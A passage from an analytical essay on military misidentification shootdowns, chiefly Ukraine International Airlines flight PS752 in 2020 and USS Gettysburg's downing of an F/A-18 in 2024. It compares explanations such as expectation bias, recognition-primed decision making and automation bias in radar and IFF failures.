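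The second launch suggests that the operator had more time than that. It came 30 seconds after the first, when the aircraft was apparently still within range, so he could probably have waited another half-minute for an answer and still been able to fire. A real cruise missile might have hit something in that time, but he would also have had longer to notice that his target was climbing.

### How a departure came to look like an attack

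A vehicle-mounted radar measures the angle between the front of the vehicle and the aircraft. To put the aircraft on a map, the system also needs to know which way the vehicle is facing. In simplified form:

```
  angle from the vehicle's front to the aircraft   (measured, correct)
+ direction in which the vehicle is facing         (set up by the crew, wrong by 107°)
= direction of the aircraft on the screen          (wrong by 107°, for every aircraft)
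```

The July 2020 report gives the error as 107 degrees and the final report as 105. The July figures for the moment of detection are:

| | In reality | On the operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing (direction from the unit to the aircraft) | 143°, southeast | 250°, roughly southwest |
| Course (direction in which the aircraft was flying) | 309°, northwest | 52° in the text, 56° on a map, northeast |
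| Distance, speed and height | – | Unchanged |

The figures of 52 and 56 degrees are both courses, and the false bearing was 250 degrees. Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, treats both courses as bearings and says the crew believed the aircraft was approaching from 52 degrees, "approximately southwest", though 52 degrees is northeast.

The course of 56 degrees shown on the map fits the radar's 107-degree orientation error better than a course of 52 does. Adding 107 to the true bearing of 143 gives 250, and adding it to the true course of 309 gives 416, which is 56 after subtracting 360. The angle between an aircraft's course and the line from the aircraft to the radar also stays the same when the radar is wrongly oriented. PS752 was actually flying 14 degrees off a direct line to the unit. A bearing of 250 and a course of 56 preserve that angle, while a course of 52 would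 make it 18 degrees. The report does not explain the four-degree difference, which may come from readings taken at slightly different moments and would not have mattered to the operator.

From Tehran, 250 degrees is roughly the direction of Baghdad, so the rotation made an airliner leaving the city towards the northwest appear to be flying towards it from Iraq. The screen did correctly show that the aircraft was getting closer to the unit.

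The wrong setting did not make the missiles miss. The Tor steers them by radio commands from its own tracking radar, so the error presumably applied equally to the missile and the target and cancelled out.

The wrong orientation also left little on the operator's screen that could reveal the error. On the Vincennes, the typed "F-14" conflicted with other data the crew could check, such as the aircraft's climb. A wrong orientation shifts every direction by the same amount, so the directions remain consistent with one another and each radar sweep shows the target moving smoothly along its false path.

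Suppose one unit in a hundred (an invented figure) has a setting bad enough to make departing airliners appear in the southwest. A given missile from Iraq is then only about 100 times as likely to appear there as a given airliner from the airport, however precise the radar is. Fifty more sweeps do not raise that ratio, because they all depend on the same setting.

### The message that did not arrive

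Iran's investigators described a chain of four events: the failed alignment, the undelivered message, the wrong identification and the launch without permission. They wrote that without any one of these, the aircraft would not have been shot down.

That may be true, but it makes the safeguards look more independent than they were. If four independent safeguards each failed once in a hundred times, all four would fail together once in 100 million. Here the first failure made the third much more likely, as the investigators acknowledged, and the second cut the operator off from people who might have corrected him.

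The only safeguard that could work without a connection was the last one, which gave an operator no authority to fire if he got no reply. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator broke this rule. It thought commanders had probably passed the authority to fire further down the chain than usual that night, but that they were very unlikely to have passed it to him.

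Binnie suggests that the coordination centre might have realised the unit was misaligned, because it had cleared PS752 for take-off four minutes earlier. That timing fits the control tower's take-off clearance, whereas Iran's military had approved the flight about 20 minutes before the operator's message. It is also unclear whether the centre that approved the flight was the one the operator tried to reach, because the Canadian team could not work out where his centre stood in the chain of command.

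Nobody outside Iran knows why the message failed. According to the final report, it does not appear in the centre's recordings. It would also be missing if the operator had never sent it, and the Canadian team could not confirm that he tried. Hajizadeh blamed either a clogged network or jamming. Gholam Abbas Torki, the military prosecutor for Tehran, found no solid support for theories of a cyberattack or outside disruption. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming either and thought an overloaded network or overworked staff more likely. They also said a network failure should have affected other missile units, but Iran has not mentioned any other units having problems.

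### The nine earlier departures

Nine airliners had already left the same airport that day, eight of them after Iran's attack on the bases in Iraq. The Government of Canada's team based its main objection on these flights, arguing that if the unit was misaligned, they should have appeared in the wrong place as well. The operator should have asked his commanders about them, as Iran's procedure required, and commanders with an accurate picture of the traffic should have noticed the error. The team concluded that the commanders "very likely missed numerous opportunities" to correct the setting or remove the operator.

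How strong this argument is depends on when the setting went wrong and when the radar was on.

| Assumption | Earlier departures the unit could have shown in the wrong place |
|---|---|
| Misaligned on arrival at midnight, radar on throughout | Nine |
| Misaligned by the move at 04:54, radar on from then | Four |
| Misaligned by the move at 04:54, radar off until 06:07 (Iran's account) | None |

The four flights in the second row left at 05:00, 05:07, 05:17 and 05:39. If Iran's account is right and standby meant the radar was off, PS752 was the first departure the misaligned unit could have detected, and the unit's crew had only a few minutes to notice anything odd.

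The Canadian team did not believe that a crew on the highest alert would have left their system on standby for more than an hour. This is a fair objection, and Iran has given no evidence for its claim. But a crew expecting an American attack might have preferred not to transmit, because anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals.

The unit fired at none of the four earlier flights, which also needs explaining. If the operator was watching them on a misaligned screen, either he recognised them as airliners or someone told him to leave them alone. In the second case, his commanders missed the error up to four times. If the radar was off, the lack of fire needs no further explanation, which slightly favours Iran's timing. The Canadian report infers from Iran's stated procedure that there were conversations about the earlier flights, but it does not describe an actual one. It also relies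 on classified information, which outsiders cannot assess.

The misalignment is plausible but unproven. Missile experts told the team that an operator could introduce an error of 105 degrees, and the team called it likely. The 100-metre move puzzled the team, because a Tor would normally drive that far under its own power and would not need realigning. It could more easily lose its orientation during a long journey on a trailer with the power off. In that case, the error would have been present from the unit's arrival around midnight and all nine flights would be relevant, but the team found nothing to confirm this.

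### Beyond one operator

Even if Iran's account of the misalignment is accurate, the operator was able to shoot down an airliner only because of what many other people had done or failed to do. Senior officers had placed missile units on high alert next to an open international airport. Their one precaution was to have the military notified of each flight, but Iran has not shown that this information went beyond the coordination centre. The final report also does not explain what the rest of the vehicle's crew were doing.

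*Mistaken Identity* (Werfelman, 2021) reports that Iran's investigators looked beyond the operator's errors and blamed ineffective risk management for failing to protect the flight. But according to the Canadian team, the investigators named no specific fault in the civil authorities' decisions or in their coordination with the military. Iran's military also repeated its risk assessment with the errors of that morning included, and again concluded that PS752 had been safe to fly and had needed no further precautions. Its method is therefore of little use for measuring the risk of a shootdown.

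The Canadians also had unconfirmed information that the operator could have been a trainer on the Tor. If so, poor basic training is a weaker explanation for this error than for those of the Patriot crews in 2003.

### What the operator could see and what he had heard

The aircraft's speed and climb, which the misalignment did not affect, should have suggested that it was not a cruise missile, but it is unknown how clearly the screen showed them. Displays of this kind typically mark an unidentified object with a simple icon. The Canadian team could not establish how precisely this one showed height, or whether the operator could see the strength of the echo, which gives a rough indication of an object's size.

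The Canadian report is not quite consistent about how hard it was to identify the aircraft. It states that a trained user with a Tor in good condition should be able to tell a large airliner from a cruise missile, but also that the system cannot easily do this by itself. These statements are compatible only if proper use includes help from command or from the vehicle's television camera. In the dark, the camera might have shown the airliner's flashing lights, although lights near the horizon could have interfered. Nobody has established whether the operator used the camera.

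PS752's transponder was working, and civil controllers received its signals, but the missile unit may not have been able to receive them. Russian IFF equipment may use a different radio band from civil transponders, and the team could not find out whether this Tor had such equipment, whether it was compatible or whether anyone had switched it on. Iran says that civil radar data reached the military's coordination centre, but it has not shown that anyone passed the data on to the unit.

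Even if the unit had received civil data, it might not have identified the airliner. The plane's reported position would have appeared in the southeast and its radar track in the southwest, so they would have looked like separate aircraft unless someone noticed that everything on the screen was shifted by the same angle. Some countries' crews mark airline routes on their displays by hand as a safeguard, but on a misaligned screen PS752 would have appeared well away from its route, so the markings would have made it look more suspicious.

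The biggest gap in the public record concerns the cruise missile warnings. Hajizadeh did not explain what had prompted them, and no public document records what the operator was told, when, or whether anyone had named a direction. If someone had told him to expect missiles from Iraq, the false bearing would have matched the warning almost exactly. The Canadian team concluded that Iran had tracked several targets that night but could not tell airliners from threats. Some of the supposed cruise missiles may therefore have been airliners too, though nobody has shown this.

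The wrong setting accounts for the error in direction. Scenario fulfilment is a natural explanation for the rest, since expectation could have led the operator to overlook the climb. But the case for it is weaker than it was for the Vincennes, because there is no public testimony from the operator.

### Claims that Iran acted on purpose

Iranian officials gave people good reason to suspect them. For three days they blamed a technical fault and denied that a missile had hit the aircraft, although the pilot of another airliner had immediately reported seeing missiles to the control tower. Workers cleared the crash site with bulldozers within hours. Iran admitted the shootdown only after Western governments announced that a missile was responsible and journalists authenticated videos of the strike.

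In February 2021 CBC News reported on a recording in which a man whom its sources identified as Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, suggested that the shootdown was an accident. He also spoke of "a thousand possibilities", including a deliberate act by infiltrators. The Canadian team read these remarks as hypothetical. The team also investigated claims that people had left the flight because they knew about the shootdown in advance. Two ticketed passengers had not boarded, for reasons unrelated to the shootdown.

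The team found no evidence of premeditation. It concluded that the operator launched the missiles deliberately but probably did not know he was firing at an airliner.

In May 2021, a month before that report, an Ontario Superior Court judge had gone further, ruling in a case brought by victims' relatives that the attack was, on the balance of probabilities, intentional and an act of terrorism. Iran did not defend the case, so nobody tested the relatives' evidence against the unit's records or the operator's testimony. The ruling made Iran liable under Canadian law, but it is weak evidence of what the operator believed.

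Iran's military courts treated the shootdown as an error. In April 2023 one of them sentenced the unit's commander to 13 years in prison and nine others to shorter terms.

### The international cases

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought two international cases. Both were still open in 2026, with no ruling on the substance.

They took the first to the International Court of Justice in 2023. They alleged that Iran had failed to take all practicable measures to prevent the aircraft's destruction and had not investigated it properly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Asked to Open Case Against Iran over Downing of Flight*. In January 2025 Iran objected that the court had no jurisdiction, which suspended the main proceedings, according to PS752 Justice, a website run by the victims' families.

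The four countries began the second case before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization in January 2024. The council decided in March 2025 that it had jurisdiction. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice a month later, which paused the council's work. In the appeal, Iran again described the shootdown as inadvertent and the result of human error, according to Babel's *UIA Flight PS752 Crash*. The four countries filed their written reply on 27 March 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran*, 2026).

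The families have also campaigned to change the international rules on accident investigations, which let the country where an aircraft comes down lead the inquiry even if its own forces shot it down. On 31 May 2026 the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda reported that the families' association had announced that these rules will be amended.

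## USS Gettysburg in 2024 and the American jets lost in 2026

In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles. They shot one down, narrowly missed the other and targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing. Everyone survived. The jets came from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, and the Gettysburg's captain was in charge of air and missile defence for the carrier's whole strike group. His crew had far more help than the Iranian operator who shot down PS752, who apparently had a misaligned radar and no contact with his commanders. The Gettysburg had encrypted Mode 5 IFF, two networks for sharing tracks and an American radar aircraft overhead.

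The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command summarised it in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the 152-page report, according to Marine Corps Times. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) describes it as the most heavily redacted of the four reports on the carrier's deployment released that day. Accounts based on the report disagree about when some events happened.

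### The evening of 21 December

The Gettysburg had reached the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later the carrier's aircraft made their first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had been attacking ships there for about a year.

Few people on the cruiser understood the plan. Members of the carrier's air wing could not remember anyone from the air-defence commander's side attending the rehearsal. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the distances at which fighters and ships would hand targets to each other. These details come from *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the redacted report.

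The ships had also spent little time working together. A shortage of supply tankers had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days, and the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

The Houthis answered the strike sooner than the crew expected. The carrier strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to a U.S. official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders kept some of the strike jets in the air as extra defensive fighters. The decision surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

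According to Shukla's chronology, all the strike aircraft had landed by 21:51 GMT. Some defensive fighters, the radar aircraft and the tankers (Super Hornets fitted to refuel other jets) were still flying.

### Two launches

At 23:23 GMT, which was 02:23 the next morning in the Red Sea, the Gettysburg's crew detected two incoming tracks. At 23:24 they announced over the radio that they were engaging one of them, and they fired a missile in what the captain believed was self-defence. Marine Corps Times puts the launches slightly later, between 23:25 and 23:26. By either account, the crew had only a minute or two between detecting the first jet and firing at it.

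That jet was one of the tankers. It was flying at 300 knots, descending through 2,000 feet, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The two men on board watched the missile leave the ship and assumed it was aimed at a drone they had been looking for. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit.

The second jet was about five nautical miles behind. According to Shukla, the cruiser fired at it 40 seconds later, while WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025) gives the interval as 92 seconds. The pilot switched on his afterburners and had a hand on the ejection handle when he saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him and fell into the sea. The ship also nearly fired at a third aircraft, but someone on board yelled "abort".

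### How each signal failed

The crew had several ways to recognise a friendly jet, and the table shows what happened to each one.

| Source | What it could have told the crew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 5 IFF | That the jets were friendly | Replies were sometimes out of date, missing from the display or not attached to the shared track |
| Link 16 | Each jet's own report of its identity and position | The link was down from about 18:15 to just after 21:00 GMT, and problems with these reports persisted |
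| Cooperative Engagement Capability, a second network that shares tracks | An identity based on other units' data | The ship had known problems with it |
| The ship's SPY-1 radar | A continuous track of each returning jet | The crew reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land |
| The E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft | A separate view from above | Its radar malfunctioned |
| Plans and voice reports | Which friendly aircraft were still in the air | The crew thought that all of them had landed |

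TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the list of IFF faults, which comes from sailors whom the investigators interviewed. These faults are distinct and have different remedies. A reply that does not attach to the shared track, for instance, may appear on one screen but not on the one the captain is using. A stale picture can mislead in the opposite direction, by leaving a friendly reply on the screen after the aircraft that sent it has moved on.

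The role of Link 16 is harder to assess. The long outage ended more than two hours before the launch, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Investigators also listed a problem with the messages that each aircraft on the network sends to report its own identity and position.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave two possible reasons in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He had heard that the ship's software tended to delay such messages, and that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at the time. If the second is true, the software did not delay this signal. Eyer wrote months before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed people who knew parts of the story.

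He also says that at least one operator on the Gettysburg had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet that the ship later shot down. The crew then shut off much of the radar so that its beam would not harm the helicopter. When they detected the jet again, they identified it as a "vampire", the navy's word for an incoming missile. If he is right, the crew had strong evidence that the jet was friendly but lost it because the reply did not stay attached to the jet's track.

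TWZ confirms that the ship reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches, but does not confirm that anyone had received the earlier reply. Accounts of the helicopter also conflict. Eyer says it had landed by the time the ship detected the jet again, while Shukla says it was still approaching when the ship fired the first missile and the flash overwhelmed the helicopter crew's night-vision goggles.

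### A fault in the logbook

In the week before the shootdown, the watch officers logged an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day. Five more occurred in the last five hours. The crew reset the equipment each time but did not report the failures to the strike group, although the strike group's standing orders required every American ship to have fully working IFF. Early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in how the cruiser's systems worked with those of other units, according to Business Insider.

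Many people knew that the IFF was unreliable, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators, who were on duty at 23:24, were unaware of the malfunction. Investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

This matters because a missing IFF reply is weaker evidence of a missile when the receiver is faulty. In an invented example, the crew thinks a contact has a 20% chance of being a missile and an 80% chance of being a friendly jet. A missile never replies, and a friendly jet fails to reply 2% of the time when the system is working.

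| State of the ship's IFF | Chance that a friendly jet seems silent | Effect of silence on the odds of a missile | Chance of a missile afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2% | Multiplied by 50 | 93% |
| Down for ten minutes in every hour | 18% | Multiplied by 5.5 | 58% |
| Down half the time | 51% | Multiplied by 2 | 33% |
| Off | 100% | No change | 20% |

If the equipment fails visibly, the crew knows that silence is not evidence, and their estimate stays at 20%. They will probably also look for another way to identify the aircraft, such as calling the carrier. If it fails without their noticing, they still treat silence as strong evidence and their estimate rises to 93%. An unnoticed fault is therefore worse than having no IFF, because it adds false evidence against every friendly aircraft in range.

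The second row is a guess at the Gettysburg's situation, with one failure an hour, each lasting ten minutes. The published accounts do not give the actual durations. Even this modest fault rate makes a missing IFF reply nine times weaker as evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The new operators could have allowed for this if somebody had read them the log.

The second jet's silence added almost nothing either, since a fault in the ship would have affected both aircraft.

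The same kind of fault can also defeat an automatic safeguard. According to Station HYPO, the Gettysburg's weapon system sends a Mode 5 query before every missile launch and will not fire at an aircraft that returns a valid reply. If the software delays the reply, the system allows the launch, as it would against a real missile. The crew cannot tell from this whether the check found no friendly aircraft or did not work.

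### "All aircraft recovered"

As the last jets flew back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. All the strike aircraft had landed by then. The crew may have heard this and, not having followed the changes to the plan, thought it included the tankers and defensive fighters, but this is only a guess.

The belief that no friendly aircraft were in the sky did more damage than any single sensor fault. A crew that is sure of this will naturally assume that anything flying towards the carrier is a missile. Suppose they still allow one chance in a thousand that such a contact is a friendly jet. Evidence that is a hundred times more likely to come from a jet than from a missile would still leave them 91% sure it was a missile. A valid Mode 5 reply might be strong enough to change their minds, but the ship kept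 losing that signal.

It may also explain why the jet's behaviour did not save it. Many anti-ship cruise missiles fly close to the sea at 500 knots or more, while the tanker was flying at 300 knots at 2,000 feet as its crew prepared to land. Investigators wrote that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. The released passages do not make clear which of these data points the operators had looked at.

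The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" rather than "friend". In Eyer's account, the group was at "Air Warning Red", which meant that it was under attack, and the ships had orders to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such an order, a friendly aircraft can become a target simply because a signal drops out, without any evidence that it is hostile. Unlike the "unknown-assumed enemy" label on the Vincennes, "unknown" did not make this assumption of hostility explicit.

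The Gettysburg's crew went further than the order required, since they believed the contacts were cruise missiles. They had fought off real ones a few hours earlier. Some had been on duty for more than nine hours, despite the change of watch, and there seems to have been confusion about whether the attack was over. Scenario fulfilment fits this well, but so does a simpler account in which the crew reasoned sensibly from false information about who was in the air and what their equipment was doing.

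### People who could have stopped it

Investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The watchstanders failed to provide "forceful backup", the navy's term for speaking up firmly, and repeatedly if necessary, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

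According to Eyer, an operator on the Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions but seems to have reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The message got stuck in the computer because of a fault that the navy's engineers had known about since 2021. Eyer adds that at least one person on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act on it.

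The strike group used "command by negation", under which the captain of the Gettysburg could fire without asking and the admiral's staff on the carrier could overrule him. This saves time against a real missile, but a superior's silence in effect counts as agreement. When the cruiser's crew announced that they were engaging, the staff had at most a few seconds to object to the first launch.

At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the ships had been treating as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

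The investigation also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. Whether he realistically could have depends on the disputed interval. Someone could have noticed the friendly symbols, told the admiral and sent an order in 92 seconds, but doing so in 40 would have been very difficult. Most of the five minutes came after both missiles had been fired, when an order could no longer have helped the first two crews but would still have protected the third aircraft. That aircraft was instead protected by someone shouting on the Gettysburg, where people had ignored or not heard other calls to cease fire.

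### The verdict and the repairs

Investigators placed most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given "the totality of information available" to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness, partly because of earlier decisions beyond his control, and that his team could not help him regain it.

The information "available" to him therefore included things he did not have in mind when he fired. Counting those things is a fair way to judge a commander responsible for knowing the state of his equipment and his crew's training. It is less useful for explaining why the picture in front of him was so convincing, which depends on what the operators told him and what they left out.

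Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, wrote that as fleet commander he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. Hodges left the ship in January 2025, at the end of a standard two-year tour, according to The Washington Times. The Navy has not published the penalties. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior official said they could range from requalifying for a watch position to proceedings under military law.

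The most important technical finding was that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board", as a Navy official told reporters. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the Navy had found several software problems in Aegis that posed some risk to their crews. By December 2025 it had spent over $55 million correcting them. That figure covers Aegis deficiencies in general, so the cost of the IFF repair alone is unclear. The official said the Navy was "on a path" to clear the backlog, which suggests that work was still going on.

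These remarks support Eyer's claim that the software was faulty, but they do not settle his more serious claim that the Navy rushed it to the Gettysburg without telling the crew about the faults. If he is right, a more diligent crew could have logged every failure without learning what caused them.

When many ships share a software fault, asking a neighbouring ship about a doubtful contact is also less useful, because that ship may fail to show the same friendly reply.

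The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. According to Shukla, the strike group sharply reduced its flying and tightened its air-defence procedures in the short term. American restrictions on Patriot after 2003 had similarly made friendly aircraft safer by limiting the weapon.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) announced the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six aircrew ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), refers to an investigation but does not give the cause of the mistake.

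According to press reports, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the American jets. The Aviationist, in its 2026 coverage, treated the fighter's involvement as an allegation. The reports are compatible with Central Command's announcement, since a country's air defences can include its fighters, but Central Command did not mention a Kuwaiti jet or the number of missiles.

Whether a fighter or a missile battery shot down the jets would matter in finding the cause, because a fighter pilot may be able to see the other aircraft and has a different radar, displays and rules. Neither the announcement nor the claim about the F/A-18 establishes that an IFF failure caused the loss of three friendly jets in one morning.

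### The F-16 near Hormuz

An American F-16 went down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. The next day, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that investigators suspected friendly fire (The Jerusalem Post, *US military says another American aircraft mistakenly targeted F-16 near Hormuz*). Central Command gave its first public explanation on 6 December (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

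Its preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The statement adds that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had just launched several drones and missiles at commercial ships and American forces, and that a full investigation is under way.

"Incorrect targeting" could mean that the other crew mistook the F-16 for an Iranian aircraft or drone. It could equally mean that they identified everything correctly but selected the wrong track, or that a missile meant for another target homed in on the F-16. Only the first would be a misidentification like those in the earlier cases. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything even hit the jet before the pilot ejected.

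## Competing explanations of why crews were sure, and the limits of investigations

Five of the losses have led to published findings detailed enough to compare.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | PS752, 2020 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong input | A military IFF reply attached to the airliner, perhaps after talk of a fighter | The label "anti-radiation missile" | A missile track | A direction setting more than 90 degrees off | The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed |
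| Its source | Person | Machine | Machine | Person, according to Iran | Person |
| What seemed to confirm it | Radio silence, the flight schedule, reports of a descent | No IFF reply | A second battery's report | Perhaps warnings of cruise missiles | No friendly IFF reply on the display |
| Was that independent? | The silence and schedule were, but they were weak. The descent reports probably were not | No, the computer had already counted the silence | Probably not, if the radars interfered with each other | Unknown | Yes, but a fault on the ship could explain it |
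| Contrary data | A climb and a civilian code, on the ship's own displays | A published return route, which the jet was following | The track's speed, which an operator could call up | Climb and speed, if the screen showed them clearly | A speed of 300 knots, and a check-in with the carrier |
| Decision window | 3 minutes 40 seconds, or less than one minute | About one minute, or less than 10 seconds | Not published | 43 seconds from detection to launch | One to two minutes |
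| Who could have stopped it | The captain, his air-warfare officer, the admiral's staff, the Sides | The crew, by waiting | The tactical director, the battery's crew | The operator, his commanders | The captain, his watch team, perhaps the admiral's staff |

No crew is known to have had a second, independent piece of evidence that pointed strongly to an attacker. Researchers have four main explanations for why the crews were sure anyway. The explanations overlap, but each implies that investigators should find different evidence.

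### Expectation

People with confirmation bias look for evidence that fits what they already believe and read unclear evidence as supporting it. Scenario fulfilment, which Navy specialists suggested as an explanation for the Vincennes crew's errors, is a strong form of this bias. If expectation caused an error, investigators should find that the instruments were right and that the crew's reports were wrong in the direction the crew expected. They should also find that people who expected something else read the same data correctly.

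The crew's expectations explain the Vincennes error fairly well. The coordinator reported a descent while the airliner was climbing, and some of the crew on the Sides recognised the airliner from its code. Expectations explain the Tornado case poorly, because Patriot's computer mislabelled the aircraft before the soldiers had any opinion about it, and the soldiers were watching for ballistic missiles, not the anti-radiation missile that the computer reported.

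Ding's *Machine Failing* rejects scenario fulfilment as an explanation even for the Vincennes, citing later studies that attribute the error to information overload and awkward displays. It quotes Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis. In the mid-1970s Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and he remembers "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but he lost the argument. After the shootdown, Admiral Crowe asked for much the same thing.

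A display error could also explain why the mistake made the airliner look hostile. If an operator reads out distance instead of height, any approaching aircraft will seem to descend, whatever the operator expects. Expectation better explains why nobody checked the report. Separating the two explanations would require a count of how often operators also misreported the height of approaching aircraft they believed were airliners, and nobody has published one.

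### Good decisions on a wrong picture

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the idea of recognition-primed decision making from interviews with fire commanders in the 1980s. Experienced commanders rarely compared options. They recognised a fire as a familiar kind, thought of the usual response, imagined how it would go, and acted unless they saw a problem. On this view, a captain who fires at what looks like an attack may be deciding well, and the mistake is in the information he was given.

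The captain of the Gettysburg, for example, faced two incoming contacts a few hours after a real missile attack, when every friendly aircraft was supposedly back on the carrier. Firing was the usual response in that situation.

In Klein's model, experienced people also reassess a situation when something they expect fails to happen. Captain Rogers did this when he held fire at 20 miles because he had detected no attack radar. Captain Carlson did it more thoroughly on the Sides. The crew that shot down the Tornado fits the model less well, because the Army had drilled its crews to engage quickly, and a soldier following a drill can act as fast as an expert without recognising the situation.

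The recognition-primed decision model rules out very little, because almost any quick, sensible action on false information fits it. It also doesn't explain where the false information came from. It is more useful for assigning blame, since it shifts attention from the captain's decision to the people and machines that supplied his information.

### Trust in the machine

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong output, or to miss something because the machine did not report it. The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case of following a wrong output, since the soldiers had almost nothing except the computer's label. The Gettysburg case looks more like missing something, because the crew saw no friendly reply and assumed there was no friendly aircraft.

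Nearly the reverse happened on the Vincennes. Aegis had the correct altitude and civilian code, but the officers believed their colleagues instead. Trust in Aegis mainly influenced people outside the ship, namely Carlson and the admiral's staff.

It is harder to decide whether the operator who shot down PS752 had automation bias. He relied on a screen that showed the wrong direction, but any operator who did not know about the fault would have done the same. Trusting a machine is a bias only when the trust exceeds what the machine's record justifies, and one accident cannot establish that record. Experimenters can measure the bias by comparing people's choices with and without a machine's advice.

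The Patriot crews dismissed many false tracks in 2003, which suggests that their trust was not blind either. The bias probably contributed to the Tornado's loss, but so did the very short time to decide and the training to engage early.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that organisations can teach automation bias. Their evidence is that the Army and the Navy used similar machines differently. Patriot and Aegis both let operators identify tracks by hand or leave it to the computer, and both have similar semi-automatic and automatic firing modes.

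Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify a single track, who could do so manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured decisions made by the system, that the Navy favoured decisions made by people, and that neither policy prevented a disaster.

Kahn and colleagues' general point is reasonable, but parts of their comparison are weak. Aegis displayed a civilian IFF code for flight 655, and the crew had to identify the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues write instead that Aegis identified it as civilian. They also describe the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, but the air-warfare officer who passed on the reports of a descent had failed to check the readout in front of him, not rejected it.

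The Navy training manual quoted on IFF failures dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the Vincennes's crew had learned. The Army's automatic default also does not directly explain every Patriot error, because in some of the incidents, according to the study itself, a soldier approved the engagement in semi-automatic mode.

The two services also had different jobs. Patriot crews were mainly waiting for ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for human judgement. With so few accidents, and no count of how many tracks each service handled, nobody can separate the effects of an organisation's habits from those of time pressure.

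The 1991 manual contains a more useful lesson than the one the study draws from it. It warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises crews to send other aircraft to look at a silent contact. But if time is short, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that distrusts its IFF would therefore treat a silent contact the same way as a crew that trusts it completely when there is no time to check.

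The Gettysburg investigation also complicates the contrast, although it was not a response to CSET. Investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Gettysburg was an Aegis ship in the service that supposedly favoured human judgement, and a human did decide to fire. Leaving decisions to people seems to offer limited protection when most of their information comes from the machine.

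### Organisational drift and tight coupling

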